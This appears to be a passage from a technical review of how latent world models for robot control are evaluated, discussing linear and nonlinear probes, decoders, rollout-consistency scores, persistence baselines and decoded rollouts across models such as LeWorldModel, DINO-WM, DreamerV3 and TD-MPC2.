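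A pretrained encoder from an unrelated task is a tougher comparison. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, developed a method that corrects a robot's world model during use by carrying past prediction errors over to the next prediction. To check that the latent contained physical information, they fitted linear probes to it on two simulated tasks, Square for one robot arm and Transport for two. They fitted the same kind of probe to the features of ResNet-18, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The errors are root mean squares on separate episodes:

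| Task | Quantity | Task-trained latent | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Hand position | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Square | Hand orientation | 10.5° | 10.4° |
| Square | Object position | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Transport | Hand position, first arm | 87 mm | 77 mm |
| Transport | Hand position, second arm | 57 mm | 61 mm |
| Transport | Hand orientation, first arm | 5.8° | 6.4° |
| Transport | Hand orientation, second arm | 4.0° | 5.3° |
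| Transport | Payload position | 84 mm | 88 mm |

The latent retains information about the robot and the objects, as An and colleagues conclude, but the ImageNet features retain about as much. The task-trained latent is somewhat better for orientation in Transport and worse for hand position in Square. These probes give little evidence that training on the robot's task made the physical state easier to read.

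They also applied the probes to predicted latents. In Square, the hand position decoded from predictions was off by 25.8 millimetres, compared with 29.6 millimetres for latents of real observations. Predictions are unlikely to be more accurate than observations, so the probe's own error probably accounts for most of both figures. The probe is therefore too coarse to detect small prediction errors, since adding an independent error of 10 millimetres to a probe error of 29.6 would raise the total only to about 31.

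### Linear against nonlinear probes

If only the nonlinear probe predicts a quantity accurately, the latent contains the information but encodes it nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this by passing the true state of the cart and pole through a fixed, invertible mixing network, which preserves all the information. A linear probe recovered the state poorly from the network's output, while a nonlinear probe achieved an R squared of 1.

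In the Two-Room task, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Maes and colleagues used linear and nonlinear probes to estimate the dot's position from DINO-WM's latent. The linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the true position, compared with 0.999 for the nonlinear probe's.

If both probes fail, the latent may not contain the quantity. But the failure could also come from a probe that is too small, too little data, or faulty labels, as with Reacher's unwrapped joint angles.

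A probe's success is also ambiguous, because a strong probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the latent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers had been training probes to identify a word's part of speech from a network's internal representation of it. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The representation doesn't encode these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the nonlinear ones were much better at learning the random labels, so they were less selective.

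Unlike a shuffled-target control, a control task uses consistent random labels, which a probe can memorise. For a cart, an experimenter could divide the track into short cells and give each cell a random number. In the 100-pixel example, the linear probe would learn these numbers as easily as the real positions, because the 100 equations have a solution for any set of labels. Its selectivity would be zero, which the shuffled-target control would not reveal. Even a linear probe can therefore be too powerful if the latent is large enough.

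Pimentel and colleagues (2020), by contrast, argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. They acknowledge that, because an encoder cannot add information about the world to its input, a perfect probe would never recover more from a latent than from the raw picture. Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, covers both positions and stresses that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information; testing for use requires interventions on the latent.

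For world models, the right probe strength depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A strong probe, with enough data and a proper test set, is the better check on whether the encoder has discarded the pole's angular velocity. A linear probe is more relevant to a planner that compares latents by straight-line distance, though the match is imperfect. If a latent arranged the cart's positions around most of a circle, neighbouring positions would stay far enough apart for the planner to distinguish them, but a linear probe would recover them poorly. Reporting the results of both probes takes little extra work.

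### Correlation and tolerance

Many probing results come as correlations, and a high correlation can hide an error that matters. Suppose the hand's position along one axis has a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, and a probe's estimates have a correlation *r* of 0.99 with the truth. After the best possible rescaling, the standard deviation of the remaining error is

15 × √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2.1 centimetres

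This error is larger than the tolerance if success requires the hand to be within 2 centimetres of its goal. If the errors were normally distributed, about a third of the estimates would be off by more than 2 centimetres in one coordinate. If all three coordinates had independent errors of this size, the median distance from the true position would be about 3.3 centimetres, and more than 80% of the estimates would be more than 2 centimetres away.

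Correlation also ignores constant offsets and errors of scale. A probe that always places the hand 10 centimetres too far left can still have a correlation of 1. Maes and colleagues report an example from PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface. Linear probes for the agent's position had almost the same correlation on DINO-WM's latent (0.977) as on LeWorldModel's (0.974), but their mean squared errors were 1.888 and 0.052 respectively. Most of the other errors in the same table are close to 1 − *r*², which suggests that the targets were standardised and that always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. If so, the DINO-WM probe did worse than that guess despite its high correlation.

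Hara and Suzuki avoid the problem by measuring probe error in centimetres and comparing it with the task's tolerance. In their version of the stacking task, the hand must end within 2 centimetres of its goal and the cube within 4. They fitted linear probes for the hand's position and tested them on 5,000 held-out frames. They probed LeWorldModel and three frozen encoders: two sizes of DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2, which other researchers had pretrained on video.

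| Source of the estimate | Median hand error |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 8.93 cm |
| V-JEPA 2 | 4.02 cm |
| LeWorldModel | 3.15 cm |
| DINOv2, small | 3.10 cm |
| DINOv2, large | 2.10 cm |
| LeWorldModel trained with a coupled hand decoder | 0.14 cm |

All four encoders without the coupled decoder miss the 2-centimetre tolerance. A larger representation does not reliably help, since V-JEPA 2 ranks last of the four and the large DINOv2 ranks first, though both produce 1,024 numbers per feature vector. If positions and errors are bell-shaped and equally spread in every direction, LeWorldModel's 3.15 centimetres corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94, but the correlation would have to be above 0.99 for 95% of the estimates to fall within 2 centimetres.

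The last row shows that the pictures contain enough detail to locate the hand to within about a millimetre, and that a 192-number latent can hold that detail. LeWorldModel's own training evidently produces a coarser encoding than necessary.

It is less clear that this coarseness stops the planner from succeeding. The planner scores predicted latents. When Hara and Suzuki probed the final predicted latent of each plan, the median error was only 1.47 centimetres, and 26% of cases fell outside the tolerance. The same LeWorldModel completed 30% of the trials, which would be surprising if it could not distinguish hand positions 2 centimetres apart. V-JEPA 2's error was also lower for predicted latents, at 1.18 centimetres, although its predictor receives the measured hand position.

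Whether a latent passes also depends on the tolerance. Hara and Suzuki chose 2 centimetres before testing their coupled decoder, because a tolerance of 4 centimetres counted too many trials as successes from the start. At 4 centimetres, only V-JEPA 2 would have failed, and only narrowly. LeWorldModel's errors for the two cubes, 1.82 and 0.96 centimetres, are well within their 4-centimetre tolerance. In PushT, its median error for the block's position is 10.8 units, within the 15-unit limit Hara and Suzuki used when scoring the block separately. A latent can therefore be precise enough for one quantity in a task but too coarse for another.

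### What LeWorldModel's latent contains

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on three tasks. Its latent encodes positions well in Two-Room and PushT. In PushT, the nonlinear probe's mean squared error is 0.004 for the agent's position and 0.001 for the block's, while a constant guess would score about 1. The block's angle is harder to decode, with an error of 0.187 for the linear probe and 0.021 for the nonlinear one, so the latent encodes the angle nonlinearly.

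The results are more uneven in OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis:

| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Hand position | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Gripper | 0.121 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Joint positions | 0.352 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| Joint velocities | 1.021 | 0.818 | 0.263 |
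| Hand yaw | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.167 |
| Cube yaw | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.916 |

LeWorldModel's nonlinear probe has an average error of 0.525 across all the quantities in the original table, which also includes the cube's full orientation. Almost none of the individual errors are close to that average, so each quantity's error needs to be reported separately.

Hand yaw is the clearest example of physical state that LeWorldModel's latent loses. The camera images must show it, because it can be recovered from DINO-WM's latent. Maes and colleagues found further evidence of the loss when they decoded LeWorldModel's predicted latents into images, which preserved the scene's layout but not the hand's angle.

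The result for cube yaw is less clear. Maes and colleagues suggest that compact latents encode fine rotation poorly. But if the cube's faces look alike, a quarter turn changes the yaw label by 90 degrees without changing the image, so no encoder can recover the difference. The T-shaped block in PushT has no such symmetry, and LeWorldModel encodes its angle.

The joint velocities need a different explanation, because both models encode each frame separately. DINO-WM's relatively low error of 0.263 probably comes from the data. A scripted controller produced the episodes, so a probe could often infer the arm's velocity from its pose. Maes and colleagues instead credit DINOv2's richer visual training. Probing episodes with random movements would help decide between the two explanations.

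Accurate readout also does not guarantee good planning. In Two-Room, linear probes read the position equally well from LeWorldModel and from PLDM, another model that learns its latent without reconstruction, but LeWorldModel reached the goal less often. DINO-WM also did better than LeWorldModel, although a linear probe read the position much less accurately from DINO-WM's latent. Maes and colleagues conclude that the predictor or the planning procedure must be causing LeWorldModel's weaker performance.

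### Positions and velocities across three models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider find the same weakness for velocities in all three models they tested. Across their tasks, position errors are mostly between 0 and 7% of the shuffled-target control, while velocity errors are between 3 and 22%. Velocity errors are much larger in models that receive camera images than in models that receive the true state, but position errors differ little.

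For the cart and pole, they also varied the input to find out why. These are the velocity errors, as percentages of the control:

| Input to the world model | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Camera, with the usual memory or three frames | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Camera, one frame only | not tested | 130.6 | 130.4 |
| Camera as usual, plus the true velocities | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

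With only one frame, the probes do worse than the control. This can happen when a probe fits chance patterns in the training episodes that do not recur in the test episodes. The result is a useful check on the method, since a single frame should not reveal velocity. If the probes had succeeded, that would have suggested the episodes were too predictable.

With three frames, the error falls to about a tenth of the control's, but the models given the true state do four to fourteen times better. Part of the gap must arise because speed is hard to estimate from small differences between frames. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel also receive the true velocities, their errors almost disappear, which mainly shows that the latent can pass those values through. DreamerV3's error only falls from 9.5% to 8.1%, so a quantity in the input does not necessarily reach the latent with full precision.

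All these figures describe latents of real observations. Latent rollout consistency measures the accuracy of predicted ones.

### Testing probes in new surroundings

Test episodes usually come from the same surroundings as the training episodes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested probes in different surroundings. They trained TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, in one room of a grid world, where the agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. They then fitted linear probes for the agent's direction and its position within the room, and applied the same probes in rooms that were new to both the model and the probes. The rules of movement were the same in every room.

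Whether the probes transferred to a new room depended on the model's input, which was a short list of numbers rather than a picture. The largest failures occurred when the input gave the agent's absolute coordinates and the new room was in a different part of the grid. Probes transferred better when the input gave the distances to the nearest obstacles, which do not change when the whole room moves.

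A probe can fail to transfer to a new room even when the latent still contains the position. Suppose a latent stores the agent's absolute coordinates perfectly, and each room is 13 cells wide. In the first room, the probe learns to treat the absolute coordinate as the position within the room. In the next room, every estimate is therefore 13 cells too high, and subtracting 13 would correct them all. Without that correction, the squared error is 169. The variance of positions spread evenly over 13 cells is 14, so R squared is 1 − 169/14, or about −11, whereas always guessing the mean position would score 0.

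The distinction matters little to a person relying on the decoder, because the displayed position is wrong either way. Someone asking what the latent contains can find out by fitting a new probe in the new room. If the new probe works and the old one does not, the information is still there, but its encoding has changed. Mesbah and Wu also compared latents without a probe, matching positions and directions across different rooms, and found that the latents' arrangement could change.

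### Why a coupled decoder still needs separate probes

A coupled decoder's loss trains the encoder to make the decoder's error small, so a small error does not show that the world model would encode the target by itself. In the earlier example with the quantities *x* and *y*, a large enough weight on the decoding loss brought the decoder's error on *y* down to zero, although the latent would have contained no information about *y* without the decoder. To find out what a world model encodes by itself, an experimenter has to train a version without the decoder, or with its gradient stopped, and probe that version.

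The decoder's error is also a poor measure of what the coupled model's latent contains. During training, it is measured on data that both the encoder and decoder have fitted, so it may be lower than the error on new episodes. If the decoder is nonlinear, its accuracy does not show whether a planner or a linear probe could recover the same quantity. The error also covers only the decoder's targets, but the decoder's loss may change how the latent encodes everything else.

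Using fresh probes on held-back frames, Hara and Suzuki found that training with only the hand as a target had made the bottom cube harder to read. Training with the two cubes as targets reduced their errors to 0.29 and 0.18 centimetres. It also reduced the hand's error from 3.15 to 1.96 centimetres, just inside the tolerance, although the hand was not a target. The coupled decoder's own error would not have shown either change.

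## Testing whether predicted latents follow the physics

A planner scores predicted latents, and a policy trained inside a world model learns from them. These latents can be wrong even when the physical state can be decoded perfectly from the latent of every real observation.

Suppose a body moves along a line at 1 metre per second, with time steps of 0.1 seconds. The encoder stores its position and velocity exactly, and a decoder reads both without error, so the model would score perfectly on a probe test of encoded latents. The predictor, however, moves the body 0.09 metres per step instead of 0.1. After one step the decoded position is 1 centimetre short, which in a real model could be less than the decoder's own error. After 30 steps it is 30 centimetres short of the true 3 metres. Someone could detect the fault from the decoded rollout alone, because the decoded velocity stays at 1 metre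 per second while the decoded positions advance at 0.9 metres per second.

*When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (Wang, 2026) proves a bound that separates these sources of error for the energy of a frictionless system. After *n* steps, the error in the decoded energy is at most the sum of the error in the first encoded state, the readout error, and *n* times the largest error that a single prediction step can add. Only the last term grows with the length of the rollout, and probing encoded latents does not measure it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) found an example in DreamerV3, where an energy-like quantity of a pendulum stayed steady while the model received new frames but drifted in rollouts.

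Prediction errors can also compound. If a model predicts that a nearly upright pole tilts slightly too far, it also predicts a faster fall, which increases the error at the next step. In other models, rollouts from different starting points gradually merge. Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *LeHami*, point out that training on short clips does little to prevent this. If each step shrinks the differences between latents by 1%, about 8% of the difference is lost over the 8 steps of their training clips, but about 40% is lost over 50 steps. They built a predictor that preserves volume in the latent space, so it cannot shrink all differences at once. With the same encoder, it beat two ordinary predictors over long rollouts, for position in four of five simulated systems and for velocity in three. Over short rollouts, the ordinary predictors did better in two of the five, so the test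 length can affect which predictor looks best.

### Two definitions of a physically correct model

Let *D* be a state decoder and *F* the true physics. The main condition in Peper and colleagues' definition, that predicting and then decoding gives the same answer as decoding and then applying the physics, can be written as

*D*(pred(*z*)) = *F*(*D*(*z*))  for every latent *z*

The formula leaves out the action; a version for a controlled system would include it on both sides. For the moving body, the left side gives a position of *p* + 0.09 and the right side gives *p* + 0.1, so the model fails the test.

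The equation is useful only if *D* also gives the correct state for the current observation. For an unpushed pendulum, a decoder that outputs "hanging straight down, at rest" for every latent satisfies the equation with any predictor, because a pendulum in that state stays there.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a faithful world model without mentioning a decoder. After a fixed number of initial observations, which give the model time to work out velocities, it must meet two conditions. Dynamics equivariance requires the predicted latent to equal the one that the encoder computes when the next observation arrives:

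pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *z*ₜ₊₁

State sufficiency, as before, means that no two physical states share a latent. The moving-body model is sufficient but violates dynamics equivariance.

A faithful model also satisfies Peper and colleagues' equation, with actions added, for every latent that real trajectories produce. State sufficiency gives each of these latents exactly one state *s*, so a perfect decoder exists, and then

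*D*(pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) = *D*(*z*ₜ₊₁) = *s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *F*(*D*(*z*ₜ), *a*ₜ)

But the decoded state can follow the physics even when the model violates dynamics equivariance. Suppose the latent has a third number for the brightness of the picture, and the predictor gets only that number wrong. This error violates equivariance, but the decoder ignores brightness, so the decoded position and velocity still follow the physics exactly. A planner that measures distances between whole latents may choose a worse plan because of the error.

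Peper and colleagues' equation is also stricter because it must hold for every possible latent, while faithfulness must hold only for latents that real trajectories produce. This difference matters when the predictor is imperfect, because its rollouts can reach latents that no observation would produce.

Checking dynamics equivariance requires only recorded observations and actions, whereas Peper and colleagues' equation also requires the true state or a simulator that can compute it. Their cart-pole and lunar lander experiments measure the squared error of the predicted physical state at increasing horizons. Splitting the encoder into one part for visual features and another for physical variables reduced that error significantly at longer horizons.

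### Latent and physical rollout consistency

No trained model meets either definition exactly, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how far each one falls short. For latent rollout consistency (LRC), they encode the start of each test episode, apply the predictor *H* times with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent encoded from what actually happened:

LRC(*H*) = 1 − Σ‖*z*_H − *ẑ*_H‖² / Σ‖*z*_H − *z̄*_H‖²

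The sums run over the episodes, and *z̄*_H is the average encoded latent at step *H*. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the rollout is no better than always guessing *z̄*_H. The score equals the variance-weighted average of R squared across the latent's dimensions. DreamerV3's predictor is random, so they average 500 rollouts from the same starting latent and score that average.

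Physical rollout consistency (PRC) applies the same idea in physical units. Frozen nonlinear probes decode each predicted latent, and the decoded values are scored against the simulator's true state using R squared, with equal weight for every quantity. Since the physical state is the same for all models, PRC does not depend on the layout of each model's latent space.

Across models, tasks and input types, the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.81. Most models with camera input score higher on PRC than on LRC. One would expect this if some of their latent error concerns details that the probes ignore, like the brightness in the example above. The ranking of models is the same with either measure.

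Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider acknowledge that PRC's probes, which are trained on encoded latents, may decode predicted ones inaccurately. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. It compares two models of a chaotic physical system. The first model's observation decoder was trained only on latents close to real observations, and the second's was also trained on long rollouts. In both models, the predicted latents drifted far from the encoded ones. When the drift was 30% of the typical distance between unrelated latents, the first decoder had an error of 0.38 and the second had an error of 0.28. Some of the error in a decoded rollout can therefore come from the decoder. Training the probes on rollouts instead could hide the predictor's errors, as with the cart placed 2 centimetres too far left.

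LRC needs no decoder, but its score depends on the latent's coordinates. If a model stores velocity multiplied by ten, errors in velocity count a hundred times as much. A high score also doesn't show that the latent contains the physical state. Suppose the track has a different colour in each episode and the latent stores only that colour. A predictor that copies the latent forward would score 100% without representing the cart.

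For this reason, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) add a retrieval test in *world2vec*. They mix the latent of the true future observation with the latents of 512 other observations and count how often the true one is closest to the prediction. The colour-only model would do badly, because it would give all frames of an episode the same latent.

### What copying the last observation scores

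A model that has learned nothing about motion may reach an R squared of 0.8, because latents often change little from one step to the next. The standard check is a persistence baseline, which uses the latest observed latent as the prediction for every future step. If successive latents have a correlation of ρ and their distribution stays the same over time, the baseline's one-step R squared is 2ρ − 1, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.8.

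Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, measured this baseline on four released world models, predicting one step of five simulator frames ahead. Copying scored above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, task and scoring method. They recommend reporting lift, which for R squared is the share of the copier's squared error that the model removes:

lift = (score − copying score) / (1 − copying score)

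On PushT, LeWorldModel scores 0.992 and copying scores 0.810, for a lift of 0.96. JEPA-WM, a model that predicts on top of frozen DINOv2 features, shows why the baseline is needed. On a task called Wall, it predicts its own encoding of the agent's measured state with an R squared of 0.956, but copying scores 0.979, with less than half the squared error. Surazhsky and colleagues have not found the cause and do not rule out a fault in their test code for that task.

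Anti-collapse losses act on the encoder, so they do not prevent a predictor from learning to copy its input. Yet 11 of 14 recent papers that report how well a world model predicts give no simple baseline. These 11 include the papers that introduced DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and Dreamer 4.

The copying baseline has to use the same latents, scoring method and horizon as the model. In a maze task, copying DINO-WM's latents scores 0.98 under one method, but −0.33 if the experimenter first averages over the image patches. *Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?* (2026) tested latent models on nine control tasks. In the task of swinging up a two-link arm, the squared error of copying was about 29 times larger after ten steps than after one. The model's ten-step error was 99.8% lower than that of copying on this task and 76% lower on a running humanoid.

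Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report persistence at every horizon and, as an example of what is achievable, a small network trained to predict the next physical state from the current one. They compute both baselines on the physical state, but compute each model's LRC on that model's latents. Since the persistence score depends on the latent, their curve is only a rough guide to how much a particular model improves on persistence.

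The moving body shows how differently these measures can describe one error. Suppose all the bodies move at the same speed and only their starting positions vary:

| | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the rollout | 1 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Error of copying | 10 cm | 1 m | 3 m |
| Lift | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| LRC, starting positions with a standard deviation of 1 m | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |
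| LRC, starting positions with a standard deviation of 0.3 m | 99.9% | 89% | 0% |

The same 30-centimetre error can give an LRC of 91% or 0, depending on how widely the test episodes are spread, while lift stays at 99% throughout. Judging whether a robot will hit a wall requires the error in centimetres.

### Adding noise to a perfect model

To see how decoding, LRC and return can come apart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started with no learned model at all. Their planner swings up the pole on a cart with the true simulator as its world model. At each decision it tries 50 random action sequences, looks 50 steps ahead, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. They then added noise of 15 different strengths, either to the predictions or to the encoder:

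| Source of noise | Latent | Decoding | LRC over 30 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | True state | Perfect | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Predictor | Invertible nonlinear mixture of the state | Nonlinear probe perfect, linear probe poor even without noise | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Encoder | State recovered from the mixture, with noise | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

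When the predictor is noisy, probes on the encoded latents don't detect the failure, because those latents remain perfect. The linear probe on the mixed latent is also misleading, since it scores badly even when the planner works well. This happens because the planner can use information that is not linearly decodable.

The noisy encoder produces the opposite mismatch between LRC and return. A small error in the starting state grows over the rollout even though the predictor is exact. The planner gets a new estimate of the state at each decision, which is probably why it tolerates errors that ruin a 30-step rollout. A low LRC therefore does not show that the predictor is inaccurate or that the agent will fail.

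### High returns from inaccurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then measured LRC for the models they had probed. They had four copies each of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel for every combination of the three tasks and two types of input, true state and camera images. LeWorldModel has no policy, so they gave it a planner that decodes each predicted latent and compares the result with the goal state.

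Schmidt and colleagues report that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from camera images despite low LRC over one second of prediction. TD-MPC2 earned returns of 911 on the pendulum and 894 on the cart and pole, out of a maximum of 1,000, but its LRC averaged only 15.5% over the three tasks. DreamerV3 earned 668 and 899, with an average LRC of 52.3%.

In all three model families, rollouts from camera images lost accuracy faster than rollouts from the true state and came close to the persistence baseline. For the cart and pole, the decoded rollouts visibly diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

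The test episodes used random actions, but a trained agent visits a narrower range of states. On episodes from each model's own controller, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel with camera input on Reacher, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing. Controllers still achieved high returns with inaccurate rollouts.

TD-MPC2's own controller searches only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value for everything later, so it may never need an accurate 30-step rollout. To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider froze its encoder and predictor and removed the reward, value and policy networks. They instead planned with the cross-entropy method on the frozen predictor, scoring each plan by the distance between the decoded states and the goal state. They tried plans of 1 to 75 steps, with three copies of the model for each task and input type.

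On the pendulum and the cart, plans of up to 10 steps scored little better than random actions. With longer plans, models given the true state reached returns of about 900, matching the original controller. Models given camera input levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart. On Reacher, both kinds of model solved the task, and planning one step ahead was enough for a return of about 950.

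The learned value and policy had evidently compensated for poor long-range predictions. The size of the drop is harder to explain because the new planner relies on a probe. If the probe decodes drifted latents incorrectly, the planner may reject a good plan because of the probe's error rather than the predictor's.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested more tasks, using a released 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 that performs 30 tasks from measurements rather than images. Across these tasks, return and LRC at 30 steps had a rank correlation of −0.11 (*p* = 0.56). Most of the two-legged walker tasks had nearly the maximum return but an LRC close to zero. LRC tended to be lower for tasks with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53).

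With only 30 tasks, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.26. The comparison also mixes tasks of very different difficulty, so improving the rollouts on any one task could still change its return. But the comparison shows that a high return is poor evidence of accurate rollouts.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results only as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They kept their three main tasks simple, deterministic and low-dimensional so that the true state is available and failures are easy to trace. They leave open how far the results extend to random, partially hidden or much more complex environments. Testing three model families also cannot show that all latent world models fail in the same way.

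### Missing velocities and mixed inputs

Inaccurate velocities could explain the poor rollouts from camera images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this with the cart-and-pole models that also received the true velocities. During a test rollout, the model got the velocities only at the start and had to predict them from then on. They trained four copies of each model, or three for LeWorldModel. The table gives LRC after 10 steps, with LeWorldModel's return in the last column:

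| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 757 |
| Camera, with the usual memory or three frames | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% | 151 |
| The same, plus true velocities | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% | 178 |
| Camera, one frame only | not tested | 27.7% | 79.4% | 171 |
| One frame, plus true velocities | not tested | 79.5% | 99.3% | 195 |

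Velocities account for much, but not all, of TD-MPC2's short-range error. They did not help DreamerV3, whose LRC fell. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that this is partly because DreamerV3 uses the velocities when it encodes an observation but not when it predicts, so its encoded and predicted latents may no longer match.

With one frame, LeWorldModel scores 79.4% on LRC, although the probes confirmed that its latent contains no usable velocity. A model can therefore score well on LRC without representing velocity. The predictor doesn't have to predict velocity if the latent omits it, and positions don't change much in 0.2 seconds.

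More accurate rollouts did not lead to higher returns either. Given one frame and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 had a return of 865 and an LRC of 5.0% after 30 steps, while LeWorldModel had a return of 195 and an LRC of 94.4%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over that range may not be enough for a planner without a learned value.

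A camera also turns the physical state into a complicated pattern of pixels. To separate this effect from missing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the picture with an invertible mixture of the cart and pole's true state, using up to three layers of mixing. LeWorldModel's LRC and return still fell as layers were added, and it solved the task only with zero or one layer. When it failed, the rollouts went wrong early.

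A world model that undid the mixing would predict as well as one trained on the true state, but training did not produce such a model, even when the input was only five numbers.

### Better rollouts without better control

To make rollouts more accurate, Schmidt and colleagues trained their model, world2vec, on the errors of rollouts up to 40 steps long instead of a single step, and had its predictor output the latent's rate of change rather than the next latent. With LeWorldModel's Gaussian regularizer, moving from 1-step to 20-step training raised LRC over one second from 59.3% to 90.2% on the pendulum, from 61.5% to 98.7% on Reacher, and from 0% to 86.4% on the cart and pole.

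World2vec also performed better on mixed inputs. With five mixing layers, it still reached a return of about 700 on the cart and pole, while comparison models trained on single steps stayed at 200 to 300. So the earlier failures were at least partly due to the training method.

With camera images, however, world2vec did not solve the cart and pole. Its return was 221 with the Gaussian regularizer and 232 with a contrastive loss, far below TD-MPC2's 894. The Gaussian version shows that LRC can improve while the latent still lacks much of the physical state. As the training rollouts lengthened from 1 to 40 steps, LRC rose from 0 to 88.9%, but the share of the state's variance that a decoder could recover barely changed, from 38.4% to 38.9%. The retrieval test gave a lower score than LRC, with the correct future observation retrieved 37% of the time.

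Rollout accuracy also did not match planning success for LeWorldModel on Reacher. Schmidt and colleagues trained one version on their own recordings of random actions. It had an LRC of 95.2% but reached only 14.7% of goals set 25 steps ahead. Another version, trained on LeWorldModel's original data, reached 81.6% with an LRC of 0. They measured both LRC scores on their own recordings, which differ from the original data. This difference explains the LRC of 0 but not why the version with accurate rollouts planned so badly.

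## What decoded states reveal about the agent, and what they leave out

A decoded rollout that goes wrong shows where the model's predictions become inaccurate, in physical units a person can check. It does not mean that the agent will fail, because agents can earn high returns with inaccurate rollouts.

Suppose someone plots a 30-step rollout of the cart and pole against what the simulator later recorded. The decoded angular velocity departs from the true value at step 6, the angle at step 10 and the cart's position at step 20. The error probably began in the angular velocity and spread to the other two. LRC would combine these errors into one score. The plot can also show that a plan breaks a physical constraint, for example by running the cart past the end of its track.

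### Reading decoded rollouts

Detecting that something is wrong doesn't require a decoder. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's "surprise", the gap between its predictions and what followed, on altered recordings. Surprise rose sharply in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. A decoder can identify which object moved and how far, which a spike in surprise does not.

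An image decoder trained on the finished model makes its predictions visible. The decoder has 196 learned query vectors, one for each patch of the image, and uses each one to produce a 16-by-16-pixel patch from the 192-number latent. The model received three real frames and then predicted the rest from the recorded actions alone. In PushT, the decoded agent and block closely followed the real ones. In OGBench-Cube, the decoded images preserved the layout and the cube's movement but lost the orientation of the robot's hand at longer horizons.

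The probes had already shown that the encoder lost the orientation, though someone looking only at these pictures might blame the predictor.

Decoding can also explain why an agent fails. Zhu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on a game in which the agent steers a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces on its own. The planner succeeded in about 1% of short trials. A linear probe located the white ball with a mean squared error of 0.005, but its error for the red ball was 0.98, about the same as a constant guess. The latent omitted the red ball's position, so plans that left the ball in very different places got nearly the same score.

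### Separating the decoder's error from the model's

Let *s* be the true state at some future step, *z* the latent encoded from the real frame at that step, and *ẑ* the predicted latent. The error that a person sees in a decoded rollout has two parts:

*D*(*ẑ*) − *s* = [*D*(*z*) − *s*] + [*D*(*ẑ*) − *D*(*z*)]

The first bracketed term is the readout error on an encoded latent, so it has to be measured first. If the cart is at 2.00 metres, the encoded latent decodes to 2.03 and the predicted latent to 2.11, then 3 of the 11 centimetres of error come from the readout and the rollout added the other 8. The second term can still overstate the predictor's error, because a decoder may inaccurately decode latents unlike those it was trained on, as Shah and Shrestha's experiment showed.

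Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with pictures in *LePlanner*. LePlanner is a controller for a frozen LeWorldModel. It proposes one plan, runs it through the predictor and corrects it three times, instead of searching through thousands of plans. For each step of a plan, the researchers show three pictures side by side: the real frame, the same frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. The difference between the first two is the error from encoding and decoding alone, and the difference between the last two is what prediction adds.

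The encoder may have discarded the detail missing from the second picture, so they go too far when they attribute any difference between the first two pictures to the decoder alone. The yaw of LeWorldModel's robot hand, for example, would be missing however good the decoder was. A strong probe trained for that one quantity can help distinguish the two causes.

Bansal and colleagues trained separate decoders for Two-Room and PushT and compared each with a trivial decoder that always outputs the average picture:

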